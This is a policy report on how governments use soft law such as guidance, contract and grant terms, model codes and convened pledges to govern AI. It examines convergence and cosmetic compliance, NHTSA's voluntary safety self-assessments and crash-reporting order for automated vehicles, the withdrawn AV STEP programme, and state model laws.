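# Soft law in AI governance: how governments coordinate rules they have no power to impose

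## What soft law is and what would count as convergence

Soft law consists of measures that set expectations for conduct but that a government cannot directly enforce on those who decline them, such as guidelines, codes of conduct, ready-drafted model laws and joint pledges. Hard law consists of statutes and regulations that carry penalties and bind everyone within a government's jurisdiction, which is its legal authority to make and enforce a rule over a given subject or party. Governments have relied heavily on soft law for artificial intelligence (AI) because legislation is slow and the government that wants a common rule often has no authority to impose one.

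For example, Executive Order 14409, which US President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers of frontier models (AI models at or near the most capable level available) to let federal agencies examine new models before release. The Washington Examiner reported in *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) that early access would last up to 30 days. Liu (2026) points out in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, that the order forbids any mandatory licence or permit, so a developer that declines breaks no law. An executive order instructs the government's own agencies. Requiring private companies in general to obtain a licence would ordinarily take an act of Congress, and Congress has not passed one.

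Lack of power only partly explains why the 2026 order is voluntary. Trump had planned to sign a similar draft on 21 May but pulled back, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). PBS reported that he said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. President Joe Biden's October 2023 order did require developers of the most powerful models to notify the federal government, according to *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), a proposal for licensed private regulators. The Trump administration rescinded that order. Washington therefore had somewhat more legal room in 2026 than it chose to use, and a government that adopts a voluntary measure may not lack the power to impose a binding one.

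### Where authority runs out

In AI policy, governments can lack the authority to impose rules in three situations: when a national government deals with states, when an agency has no regulatory power, and when a country deals with other countries or foreign companies.

In a federal country, the states or provinces make their own laws. The US Supreme Court held in Murphy v. NCAA (2018) that Congress cannot issue orders directly to state legislatures. Congress can override state laws with a federal statute, but AI bills have stalled. Liu cites the AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in 2024 and again in December 2025 but which has never reached a floor vote. Some states have passed their own laws, including a broad AI statute in Colorado in 2024 and a law on frontier models in California in 2025. An executive order of 11 December 2025 then sought to limit state regulation.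 *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, by the lawyer Marco Pasqua, describes the two levels of government as on a potential collision course.

A public body can also know a subject well and have no mandate to regulate it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, and no company has to follow it. Agencies that do regulate also lack authority when a risk lies outside their remit. Marchant (2019), in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, lists technological unemployment and biased algorithms among the AI concerns that no existing agency's jurisdiction covered. Even where the remit is clear, an agency may not yet know how to write the rule. In a conversation published by the Carnegie Council (2021), Gary Marchant, a law professor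 at Arizona State University, recalled a closed meeting on nanotechnology some 15 years earlier. Every federal agency there said it would have to rely on soft law at first, because regulation needed agreed definitions and measurement methods that would take about ten years to develop.

The gap is widest between a country and companies that build their models elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studies nineteen countries and the European Union, none of which hosts a frontier developer. It describes each jurisdiction as having to govern models from companies it can neither license nor tax. Its example is sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce such imagery depends on the developer's training data and safety tuning, but users can produce it wherever the model is available. These governments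 can punish users but have little influence over the developer's choices.

### Five tools, and why anyone complies

Marchant defines soft law as instruments that set "substantive expectations that are not directly enforceable by government". Contract and grant terms fit this definition badly. If a supplier agrees in a contract to test its AI system for bias and then doesn't, the government can enforce the term directly by withholding payment, ending the contract or suing. But a company that never bids for the contract can ignore the term. Marchant treats such conditions as indirect enforcement, as when a grant agency funds only those who follow a voluntary code. Contract and grant terms do count as soft law if we define it by what a government can do to those who decline them, though they are close to hard law.

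Governments use five tools of this kind.

| Tool | Whom it addresses | What makes them comply | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance: recommendations that a public body issues and nobody has to follow | Companies, agencies, other governments | Reputation; fear of regulation later; insurers and courts that treat the guidance as good practice | Nothing directly |
| Procurement condition: a requirement in a government contract | Suppliers, and often their subcontractors | The wish for the contract | The contract |
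| Model code: a ready-drafted law, rule or bulletin | Legislatures and regulators in many jurisdictions | Less drafting work; companies that lobby for uniform rules | Little, apart from rules that differ from the neighbours' |
| Funding condition: a requirement attached to a grant | States, cities, universities or firms that want the money | The money | The grant |
| Convening power: the ability to gather companies or governments and obtain joint promises | Whoever receives the invitation | Publicity; access to officials; hope of avoiding a statute | Standing with the host |

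The tools differ in the last column. Anyone who refuses a procurement or funding condition loses the contract or grant, though courts limit how far a national government may use money to pressure states. The other three tools depend on motives that the government does not fully control.

Those motives can be strong. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, Marchant's colleague at Arizona State, sorted them into three groups in the Carnegie Council conversation. Sometimes organisations follow a government's stated expectations because they expect a binding rule if they don't. Sometimes an industry writes its own rules to prevent legislation, as US video game publishers did when they set up a rating board and so avoided mandatory labels. Sometimes organisations comply to improve their reputation or protect themselves against lawsuits.

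Outsiders can impose penalties that the issuing government cannot. Marchant suggested several in 2019. An insurer could refuse liability cover to a company without a risk programme, and a court could treat departure from a well-known voluntary standard as evidence of negligence. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could act against a company that publicly commits to a code and then breaks it, on the ground that the promise deceived customers. In 2021 Marchant pointed to a case where such pressure already works, in which leading journals publish stem cell research only from scientists who show that they follow the field's agreed standards.

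When none of these levers is available, soft law can fail. In 2012 the Obama administration published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary code of seven rights that it said it wanted Congress to enact. A draft bill followed in 2015, but industry thought it excessive, consumer groups found it full of loopholes, and it never gained a sponsor. Liu compares this with NIST's voluntary framework for cybersecurity, which the federal government could impose on its own agencies through their budgets and pass on to its contractors. The government had no similar leverage over the consumer internet, since it was not Facebook's customer and did not pay for Google's computers. Two cases from different policy areas cannot prove this explanation, and Liu also notes that privacy divides the parties. But the explanation can be tested, since it predicts that soft law should have the most effect where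 the government is also a buyer or a funder.

### How much AI soft law there is

The fullest count of AI soft law programmes comes from Gutierrez and Marchant at Arizona State University, who found 634 published between 2001 and 2019. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* summarises their results. About 90% of the programmes date from 2017 to 2019. Public bodies created 36% of them, and alliances of government, companies and non-profits created another 21%.

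About 30% of the programmes publicly mention any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Marchant reported the same finding in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), writing that some two-thirds offered no public means of ensuring that they would deliver on their promises. Even the 30% overstates how many programmes had strong enforcement. *Soft law 2.0*, a further account of the project, shows that the mechanisms include staff training, internal committees and a commitment from senior managers, as well as verification by an outside party. A company that appoints an ethics committee counts as having a mechanism even if the committee never stops a product.

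According to *Soft law 2.0*, 54% of the programmes were recommendations or strategies and 25% were statements of principle. Standards made up about a tenth, and Hadfield and Clark report that roughly half of those dealt with autonomous vehicles. Certification schemes and other voluntary programmes made up 2.5%. The database has no category for contract terms, grant terms or model statutes, so it mostly measures guidance, the tool with the mildest consequences for refusal. Even the word "procurement" appears in only 44 of the 634 programmes, as Gutierrez reported in The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022).

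The count has acknowledged limits. Its search covered mainly English-language material, with machine translation for some of the rest, and stopped at December 2019. Gutierrez guessed in mid-2021 that another 200 programmes might already have appeared. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a later dataset of more than 1,400 AI standards from four standards bodies alone, and criticises overlapping and competing efforts. Gutierrez and Marchant predicted in 2021 that soft law would remain the dominant form of AI governance. Since then the European Union has enacted its AI Act, a binding statute whose requirements Pasqua traces in part to voluntary ethics guidelines of 2019. A soft measure can therefore shape later law even if few companies followed it at the time.

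### Convergence, and its imitation

To test whether a large number of similar documents means that AI governance is becoming uniform, we need a definition of convergence. *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) defines it as the growing similarity of policies over time. The paper measures the degree of convergence by the fall in the standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread around their average.

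Suppose three states require companies to keep records of automated decisions for 1, 3 and 8 years, and five years later the periods are 4, 5 and 6 years. The average has risen from 4 to 5 and the standard deviation has dropped from about 2.9 to about 0.8, so the rules have converged and become stricter on average. If each state had instead added two years, giving 3, 5 and 10, the average would have risen to 6 but the spread would not have changed, so the rules would have become stricter without converging. Holzinger and Knill also ask how many jurisdictions a process reaches, because a small group can converge on a rule that moves it further from everyone else.

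A rule can also be popular without producing convergence. Political scientists use the word diffusion for the process by which one government's choice influences the next, and *Transnational diffusion*, a review of that research, notes that diffusion can lead to greater similarity but need not. Ten legislatures may adopt the same model law and each amend it until the ten versions differ as much as the old statutes did.

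In this report, convergence has to cover practice as well as rules, because a voluntary text is so easy to adopt. Holzinger and Knill look only at what governments adopt. They argue that a policy's effects depend on too many other things, and that the adoption of a programme is "a poor predictor of its implementation". That restriction is sensible for comparing statutes, but for soft law it would leave out the main thing one wants to know, which is whether practice has converged.

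Documents can become more alike without any change in practice. Kimberly Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) explains how this happens in company law. US law reduces a company's liability for wrongdoing if the company can show that it had an "effective" internal compliance system. The outward signs of such a system, such as a code of conduct, are easy to copy, and a court reviewing a violation afterward has trouble telling whether the system ever worked. A company that profits from misconduct can therefore set up a system, gain the legal protection and continue the misconduct. Krawiec found little evidence that compliance systems reduced misconduct and growing evidence that they did not. Honest companies also have to buy these systems, useful or not, because not having one would count against them in court.

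Cosmetic compliance means adopting a rule's documents or labels without changing the conduct the rule is meant to govern. Krawiec does not accuse most managers of bad faith, and her evidence predates modern AI. The mechanism still applies to AI governance because it needs only a reward for having the document and conduct that outsiders cannot easily see, and both are common there.

Researchers in other fields have found the same pattern. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described decoupling, in which organisations adopt the formal structures that others expect of them but keep their daily work separate. They need not intend to deceive anyone. A hospital or school may set up the expected committee and then find that the work goes better without it. The political economist Andrew Walter used the term mock compliance for East Asian governments that accepted international financial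 standards on paper after the crisis of 1997–98 but enforced them weakly. States, like organisations, can comply cosmetically, for instance by passing a model law without providing staff to apply it.

### Four questions for each measure

Judging a soft-law measure means asking separately who signed or adopted it, whether the texts became alike, whether conduct changed, and whether conduct would have changed without it.

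Signatures are usually a matter of public record, but their number should be compared with the number of parties that could have signed. Marchant warns that in voluntary schemes the "good guys" comply and the "bad guys" do not, so if only the fifteen most careful companies sign, the riskiest conduct may not change.

Whether texts have become alike depends on which feature one compares. Schwab and colleagues found that the twenty jurisdictions they studied "converge on form, but diverge on force". They looked at four areas: assessment of systemic risks, evaluation of models, prohibitions, and reports of serious incidents. Sixteen of the jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction legally required a model developer to evaluate its model.

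Evidence on conduct is scarcer, and much of it comes from the companies themselves. Self-attestation is a company's own statement that it meets a requirement, with no outside check. Third-party assessment is better evidence because an independent body does the checking, but an assessor who examines only paperwork will miss what Krawiec describes.

The hardest task is finding out whether conduct would have changed anyway, and an invented example shows why. A national labour agency has no power over hiring software, so it publishes a code in which it asks employers to test such software for bias every year. Of the 100 large employers that use the software, 60 sign the code and 40 do not.

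| Employers who run the yearly test | Before the code | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 signers | 30 (50%) | 48 (80%) | +30 points |
| 40 non-signers | 4 (10%) | 16 (40%) | +30 points |

The number of employers running the test rose from 34 to 64, but the share that test grew by 30 points among both signers and non-signers. Subtracting one gain from the other gives an estimated effect of zero for the code. An official could still defend the code accurately by citing the signers' gain alone, or by saying that signers are now twice as likely to test as non-signers, 80% against 40%. But signers already led by 40 points before the code existed, because the agency attracted employers that were already more careful.

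An outside event may have influenced both groups, such as a large insurer starting to ask for test results or a newspaper exposing a biased hiring tool. Holzinger and Knill list this kind of cause among their explanations for convergence between countries, since governments under the same pressure can reach similar answers without contact.

Zero may still be the wrong answer, because it is right only if the code had no influence on employers who did not sign. Suppose that without the code both groups would have risen by only 15 points, and that non-signers gained their other 15 points by copying signers or because consultants had started selling the test to everybody. The code would then account for 9 of the 18 new testers among signers and 6 of the 12 among non-signers, half of the total change. The table is the same whether the code caused none of the change or half of it, because the answer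 depends on what would have happened without the code, which nobody can observe.

The threat of hard law makes it even harder to tell what caused a change in behaviour. If employers began testing because they expected a statute, the cause could be the threat itself or the code that announced what the statute would require. In Gutierrez's account of why organisations comply, the two often work together, and counting employers cannot separate their effects.

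Better data can narrow the range. Figures from several years before the code would show whether testing was already rising. Employers in a neighbouring country with no code but the same insurers and news coverage would make a fairer comparison than domestic employers that did not sign. Neither comparison is possible where a measure reached a whole industry at once and nobody measured the conduct beforehand.

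## Voluntary safety reports for automated vehicles in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety agency within the US Department of Transportation, has far more power over its subject than most bodies that issue guidance on AI. It writes the safety standards that every new car sold in the country must meet. It can also order manufacturers to recall vehicles with safety defects, even defects that no standard covers. It could write a standard for automated driving systems (ADS), which perform the whole driving task at levels 3 to 5 of the scale used by the engineering society SAE International. Since 2016 it has instead invited developers to describe their safety work voluntarily. In 2021 it also ordered much of the same industry to report crashes, which allows a comparison of voluntary and compulsory disclosure under one agency.

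### Why an agency with power chose guidance

Car manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet NHTSA's standards. The agency does not approve models before sale, but it tests some vehicles afterwards. This works when a standard contains a test with a clear result. The brake standard, for example, requires a parking brake to hold the car still for five minutes on a 20 percent slope, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

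Nobody had a comparable test for the task of driving. An automated car has to notice cyclists and animals, obey a police officer directing traffic by hand, and pull over safely when a sensor fails. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, which justify the voluntary scheme to the White House budget office, NHTSA explains that the technology is changing quickly and that no single standard exists for measuring how well a company handles each safety problem. The regulators in Marchant's account of nanotechnology gave a similar reason for starting with soft law.

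Automated cars reached the road despite the lack of a standard. A car with a steering wheel and pedals can meet the existing standards even when software drives it, so its developer needs no federal permission. Only vehicles without manual controls have trouble meeting the standards, because many of them assume a human driver. Makers of these vehicles need an exemption, which the law ordinarily limits to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer.

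NHTSA's first guidance, issued in September 2016, included a 15-point "Safety Assessment" for manufacturers and developers and a model policy for state governments, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's archived web page *Automated Vehicles*. A year later, under a new administration, NHTSA replaced this guidance with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0: A Vision for Safety* (ADS 2.0), which cut the 15 points to 12 by dropping privacy, ethical considerations, and registration and certification.

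Under the 12 remaining elements, a developer should define the system's "operational design domain", meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which it is meant to work. The developer should also explain how the car detects and responds to objects and events, and how it reaches a safe state when something goes wrong, for instance by stopping outside the traffic lanes. The other nine elements cover the overall design process, testing and validation, communication with people inside and outside the car, cybersecurity, occupant protection in a crash, behaviour after a crash, data recording, consumer education, and compliance with traffic law.

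For most of its 12 elements, ADS 2.0 encourages companies to have a documented process but sets no minimum performance standard. A company can have a well-documented method for testing its fallback manoeuvre and still have a fallback that often fails. The guidance also invites developers to publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA), a summary in any format of how they address the elements. This is a mild form of self-attestation, since the company describes its approach without certifying that it meets any particular threshold.

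### Who published a report

Waymo, Google's sister company, published the first report in October 2017, and General Motors and Ford had followed by September 2018. Uber published one later that year, some months after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. By early 2019 there were 12 reports, and NHTSA praised the companies by name in *U.S. Department of Transportation Recognizes Companies for Publicly Releasing AV Safety Self-Assessments*. Such praise was about the only direct reward the scheme offered.

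The best measure of participation comes from *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice in which NHTSA sought approval to continue the scheme. Staff identified 59 companies as of October 2024 and found that 27 of them, or 46%, had published a report in seven years. They compiled the list from the agency's own index of reports, California's list of permit holders and the companies that had reported crashes under the compulsory order, then removed those no longer operating in the United States. The list left out any company that had no published report, no California permit and no reported crash, so the true share was probably somewhat lower than 46%.

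Cost is unlikely to explain why more than half of the companies published no report. NHTSA estimates that a report takes about 600 hours, worth $70,596, which is a small sum for a company building a driverless car. The agency points out that some of the 32 non-publishers may have been too new to have much to describe. But it previously planned for 20 reports a year and now expects four.

The agency also knew of no company that had updated its full report, although two had added an appendix on matters outside the guidance. Its records may be incomplete. They date only one report to 2018 and one to 2019, and leave six undated, so they include at most eight reports from a period in which 12 companies published. Either the agency lost track of some early reports or it recorded later editions under their new dates, in which case a few companies did update their reports.

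By August 2026, the index on NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page listed 26 companies. It also named nine whose links the agency had removed as inactive, including Uber, Lyft, Argo AI and the truck developer TuSimple. Several of the nine had closed or left the field. Bosch, one of the first 12, was on neither list. Some of the 26 were no longer active developers either, since Apple gave up its car project in 2024 and Nuro bought the truck company Ike in 2020.

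Tesla, the most conspicuous absence from the index, has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025. Because NHTSA lists only companies that have published a report, readers cannot tell whether a missing company refused or has not got round to it. A public list of non-participants would have taken the agency little work, since its staff had already compiled one to count the 59, and it might have made refusal more embarrassing.

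### What the reports contain

Critics have compared the reports to marketing brochures, and NHTSA's own description partly supports the comparison. The agency expects "a high-level summary" that lets a company showcase its approach to safety without revealing its intellectual property. Companies publish either a general safety page on their website or a designed publication, and each chooses its own layout and wording.

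The reports' stated aims are to show the public that companies are considering safety and cooperating with the department, to encourage the industry to set its own norms, and to build trust. NHTSA did not design them as safety tests, so it would be unfair to judge them only as failed tests. Companies can meet most of these aims by publishing a report. Only the norm-setting aim concerns companies' conduct, and NHTSA gives no measure of whether the reports have advanced it.

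The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, welcomed the continuation of the scheme. But in comments that NHTSA summarises, two IIHS researchers objected that the agency does not ask companies for any plan to share information that outsiders could use to check their safety claims. They wanted each company to state where it would publish its crash data and its exposure data, which is mostly miles driven. A crash count means little without mileage, since ten crashes in 100,000 miles would be alarming but ten minor ones in 10 million miles might be very good.

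The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate, went further. After investigating the Tempe death, it recommended in 2019 that NHTSA make the reports compulsory and set up a process for evaluating them. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, made the same two recommendations in response to the renewal, writing that "simply extending the collection period is insufficient". NHTSA told both bodies that the renewal concerned only the existing 2017 guidance and left the contents unchanged.

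NHTSA gave a similar answer when a truckers' association asked it to make reporting compulsory under AV TEST, a later voluntary scheme in which companies and states share basic information about road tests. According to FreightWaves' *NHTSA rejects call to make AV test reporting mandatory*, the agency said the project existed to give the public high-level information, and that collecting data for judging safety was outside the project's scope. An association spokesman found this confusing, since NHTSA has the authority to require such data.

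NHTSA has used the reports as a starting point for research meetings with developers, and states have used them to brief police and emergency services. According to the supporting statement, states that require permits also review a company's report before issuing one, although the 2025 notice describes this more cautiously, as something that some states may consider. In states that do this, the voluntary report has some of the force of a permit condition.

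The record provides little evidence on the four questions set out earlier. Slightly under half of the industry took part. The reports cover a shared list of topics, but each company chose its own format, so it is hard to say more about how similar they are. There is almost no evidence about conduct, because the reports contain no common measurements and nobody recorded what developers were doing before 2017. Developers would have had to work on sensors, fallback and cybersecurity anyway to build a self-driving car. The guidance may have prompted some of them to document that work better, but publication alone is very weak evidence that it did.

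### The crash-reporting order of 2021

In June 2021, NHTSA made crash reporting mandatory through its Standing General Order, which requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes or face fines that accumulate daily. The order covers vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS) and those with Level 2 driver assistance, where the system steers and controls speed but a human has to supervise. A crash counts if the system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

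The order originally gave companies one day to report a serious crash, such as one involving a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment or a pedestrian. They reported less serious crashes of ADS vehicles monthly. NHTSA publishes the data and uses them to open defect investigations, which can lead to recalls.

The case of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows the difference in force between mandatory and voluntary reports. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, then dragged her along the road. Cruise's mandatory reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and accept closer reporting requirements. General Motors had been among the first to publish a voluntary safety report, in January 2018, and is still listed in the index. Companies face no equivalent penalty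 for omitting something from a voluntary report, unless the omission amounts to deceiving consumers or investors under other laws.

The order also applies to companies that never volunteered a safety report, including Tesla. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had filed many of its required reports months after the crashes.

Under the order, companies report crashes but not total mileage. The data can reveal a pattern, such as repeated collisions with parked emergency vehicles, but cannot by themselves give a crash rate or show that one company is safer than another. IIHS asked for public exposure data in the voluntary reports partly because the compulsory reports do not include it.

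NHTSA has amended the order three times, and the latest amendment loosened it. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced a framework for automated vehicles that kept the order but promised to remove "unnecessary and duplicative requirements", as AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework* reported. Since June 2025 companies have had five days instead of one to report a serious crash. They no longer have to report minor ADS crashes with damage below $1,000, or Level 2 crashes whose only serious consequence was a vehicle needing a tow. Reporting is still mandatory for other crashes the order covers, and the penalties still apply.

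### AV STEP, a bargain that companies did not want

In December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, NHTSA proposed a voluntary national programme for evaluating and overseeing vehicles with automated driving. Under the *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (AV STEP), companies would have disclosed much more than in a self-assessment, and in return they could have received easier exemptions from the vehicle standards.

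Covington's *NHTSA Proposes New Autonomous Vehicle Program* (2025), a law firm's analysis, describes how AV STEP would have worked. A company would apply at one of two steps. Step 2 was for vehicles whose systems carried more responsibility, so NHTSA expected more mature technology and closer scrutiny at that step. An independent third party would assess each application, an outside check that self-assessment lacks. NHTSA would then issue a letter setting out the terms of participation, and the company would have to report regularly.

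| | Safety self-assessment | Standing General Order | AV STEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 2017 | 2021 | Proposed in December 2024 |
| Who takes part | Any developer that chooses to | Every company NHTSA names | Companies that apply and win acceptance |
| What they disclose | A summary of their approach to 12 safety elements | Individual crashes | Safety processes and operations, with regular reports |
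| Who checks | Nobody | NHTSA, through investigations | An independent assessor, then NHTSA |
| What refusal costs | Nothing | Fines | The programme's exemption route |
| Position in December 2026 | Open; NHTSA is preparing new guidance | In force, with lighter reporting since 2025 | Withdrawn |

According to Crowell, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main carmakers' association, warned that the programme's reporting burden would probably outweigh its benefit for most potential applicants. In its March 2025 comments, the association suggested that overriding state and local rules for participants could encourage companies to join (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2025). The National Safety Council, a safety charity, asked NHTSA to make the programme mandatory.

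NHTSA withdrew the AV STEP proposal on 26 June 2026. The agency had intended the program to bring a large volume of automated driving under its oversight, but it concluded from the comments that participation would be low. It also cited disagreement over federal and state roles and doubts about the independent assessors. In its official summary, the agency also said it had made progress on other initiatives in the meantime.

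Those initiatives had removed much of the remaining reason to join AV STEP. In April 2025 NHTSA extended its exemption programme for imported vehicles to domestic ones, and in June 2025 it announced faster handling of general exemptions. NHTSA describes the new process as more dynamic and flexible, with terms that can change as the technology matures. In 2026 it granted the first exemption for commercial robotaxis built without a steering wheel or pedals (Fischer 2026, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*). A company could now hope for much of what AV STEP offered without joining it. The carmakers' complaints came before these changes, so the changes cannot have caused the initial lack of interest.

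AV STEP had little to offer developers whose cars had ordinary controls, because they did not need an exemption. Voluntary programmes that trade benefits for disclosure depend on the government having something that companies want and cannot easily get elsewhere. Only a minority of vehicles needed the exemptions NHTSA could offer, and the agency then began to grant them separately from AV STEP.

### Federal bills and the plans for new rules

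In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have required developers to submit safety assessments similar to the voluntary self-assessments. A companion bill stalled in the Senate the following year.

According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a new SELF DRIVE Act proposed in 2026 would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of automated vehicles and would require NHTSA to write a safety standard very different from any existing one. It would also limit what states and cities may regulate. A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Representative Debbie Dingell, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the draft, but predicted that the parties would eventually agree.

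A broader bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, fared better, clearing the House Energy and Commerce Committee in May by 48 votes to 1. Its many provisions include some on misleading claims about automation. Consumer Reports (2026) expected Congress to fold it into the surface transportation bill, which funds roads and transit for about five years at a time. The House transportation committee passed its own version of that bill the same month. Wilson (2026) reports in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that safety groups say this version would allow a rapid rollout of untested automated vehicles.

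Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Congress had extended the existing transport programmes only until 11 December, according to the American Public Transportation Association's bulletin *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026). After the Democrats won the House in November, advocacy groups petitioned them to drop the transportation bill. Representative Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the committee, said it would not start from scratch.

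NHTSA has started to move towards binding rules under the powers it already has. An entry in the regulatory agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget describes a planned rule on testing how well automated systems drive. It gives October 2026 as the date for an advance notice, in which the agency asks for comments before drafting a rule. Nine years after voluntary reporting began, the entry states that there is still no uniform approach to assessing the safety of these vehicles. NHTSA gave a similar reason for originally choosing guidance.

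The Department of Transportation's national strategy of 3 September 2026 sets out plans for safety standards for automated vehicle competency. The department's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* calls them the first such standards. The strategy itself creates no obligations. NHTSA is also preparing new voluntary guidance to succeed ADS 2.0, according to Fischer, who expects it to cover remote operation, over-the-air software updates, dealings with emergency services and companies' safety management systems. The department proposes no change to the division of authority under which NHTSA regulates the vehicle and the states control licensing, registration and traffic law.

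## Model laws for the states on automated driving and on insurers' use of AI

Because the states control licensing, traffic law and insurance, a company that runs driverless cars in five states can face five sets of rules. Congress has not overridden these rules, and several bodies have instead offered the states model codes. A federal law of 1945 also leaves insurance regulation mainly to the states. Nearly half of them adopted a model text on insurers' use of AI within 16 months, but none seems to have adopted the model statute on automated driving.

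### The drafts on offer

NHTSA published the federal Model State Policy in September 2016 as part of its first guidance on automated vehicles. It asked states to leave vehicle performance to the agency and to concentrate on licensing, traffic law, insurance and liability. It suggested that each state name a lead agency, require companies to apply before testing, and ask them for proof that they could pay $5 million in damages. The $5 million figure followed California's 2012 statute on autonomous vehicles, which had set the same sum.

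A year later ADS 2.0 replaced the policy with a shorter list of best practices for legislatures, such as reviewing traffic laws that might block automated driving. It also sought less uniformity among state laws. A Montana Legislature briefing paper quotes it as stating that the goal "need not be uniformity or identical laws" and that "sufficient consistency" would be enough. Two more federal documents followed by 2020, but the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) still describes the states as having worked with limited guidance from NHTSA.

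The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA) represents the officials who run licensing and registration in US states and Canadian provinces. Its guidelines on automated vehicles, published in 2018 and revised since, recommend a lead agency, a committee drawn from several departments, and permits for test vehicles. AAMVA's members can change forms and procedures themselves, but changing who legally counts as the driver generally takes a statute.

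The Uniform Law Commission, whose members are lawyers appointed by state governments, has drafted model laws for the states since 1892. Every state has adopted its best-known product, the Uniform Commercial Code, in some form, according to the Transportation Policy Research Center's *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act Implications for Alabama* (2021). In July 2019 the Commission approved a draft law on automated driving, the *Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act* (2019).

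State traffic law generally assumes a human driver who holds a licence and receives the tickets. The Uniform Act puts a company in that position and calls it the "automated-driving provider". The provider might be a software developer, carmaker, fleet operator or insurer. To qualify, it must have taken a substantial part in developing an automated driving system, registered with NHTSA as a manufacturer, or sent NHTSA a safety self-assessment. The last option would have given those voluntary assessments a legal use. The provider then declares, under penalty of perjury, that it can fulfil the role and that evidence shows its cars can obey the state's traffic rules.

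States would enforce this through vehicle registration. An owner could register an automated car only if a recognised provider had designated the car as one of its own, and an unregistered car cannot use public roads. In an example from the Commission's comments, a carmaker sells automated cars to consumers, who own and register them, but the carmaker is the legal driver whenever the system is driving. The drafters expected companies to volunteer as providers because few people would buy a car they could not use.

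The Act would also let a passenger ride without a driving licence if the car drives itself for the whole trip. Someone whose car can drive itself only on freeways would still need a licence, because pulling over on the shoulder where the freeway ends does not complete the trip.

Another clause deals with travel between states. If two states had similar laws, a provider recognised in one would automatically count as the provider in the other. The clause would not help the first state to adopt it, but would become more useful as more states did.

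The Act does not cover testing, remote driving or systems that only assist a driver, and it leaves insurance to each state's existing law. State vehicle codes vary so much that the drafters left each state to fit the Act into its own. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called the draft a step in the right direction in *Uniform Law Commission Can Improve Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act*, but advised states to hold off until the Commission fixed two problems, including the lack of any bar on local rules.

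No state appears to have enacted the automated-driving act. The Uniform Law Commission's online catalogue lists 42 states for its act on athletes' agents but gives no figure for this one. The catalogue omits figures for most acts, so the gap alone would prove little. But states have kept legislating on automated driving since 2019, and the statutes that Arizona passed in 2021 and Texas in 2025 do not tie a car's registration to a declared provider.

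### A shared vocabulary

By June 2025, 34 states had enacted laws on automated vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service. Legislators in 25 states introduced 67 more bills in 2025, according to a national database cited in Stateline's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules* (2025).

The contents of these laws vary widely. Using IIHS data, the Transportation Policy Research Center (2023) counted 18 states that did not require an operator in the vehicle for at least some levels of automation, eight that did, and five that did not address the matter. State rules may also differ on points such as licensing, registration, equipment and insurance, according to the National Academies' *Multistate Coordination and Harmonization for AV Legislation* (2024).

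The states agree much more on terminology, most of which comes from SAE International's standard J3016. It sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, with at most warnings or momentary help, and at Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both while the person watches the road. A Level 3 system does the whole driving task in limited conditions but may prompt the person to take over. A Level 4 system, such as a robotaxi, needs nobody to take over within the conditions it is designed for. Level 5, which no company sells, would work anywhere.

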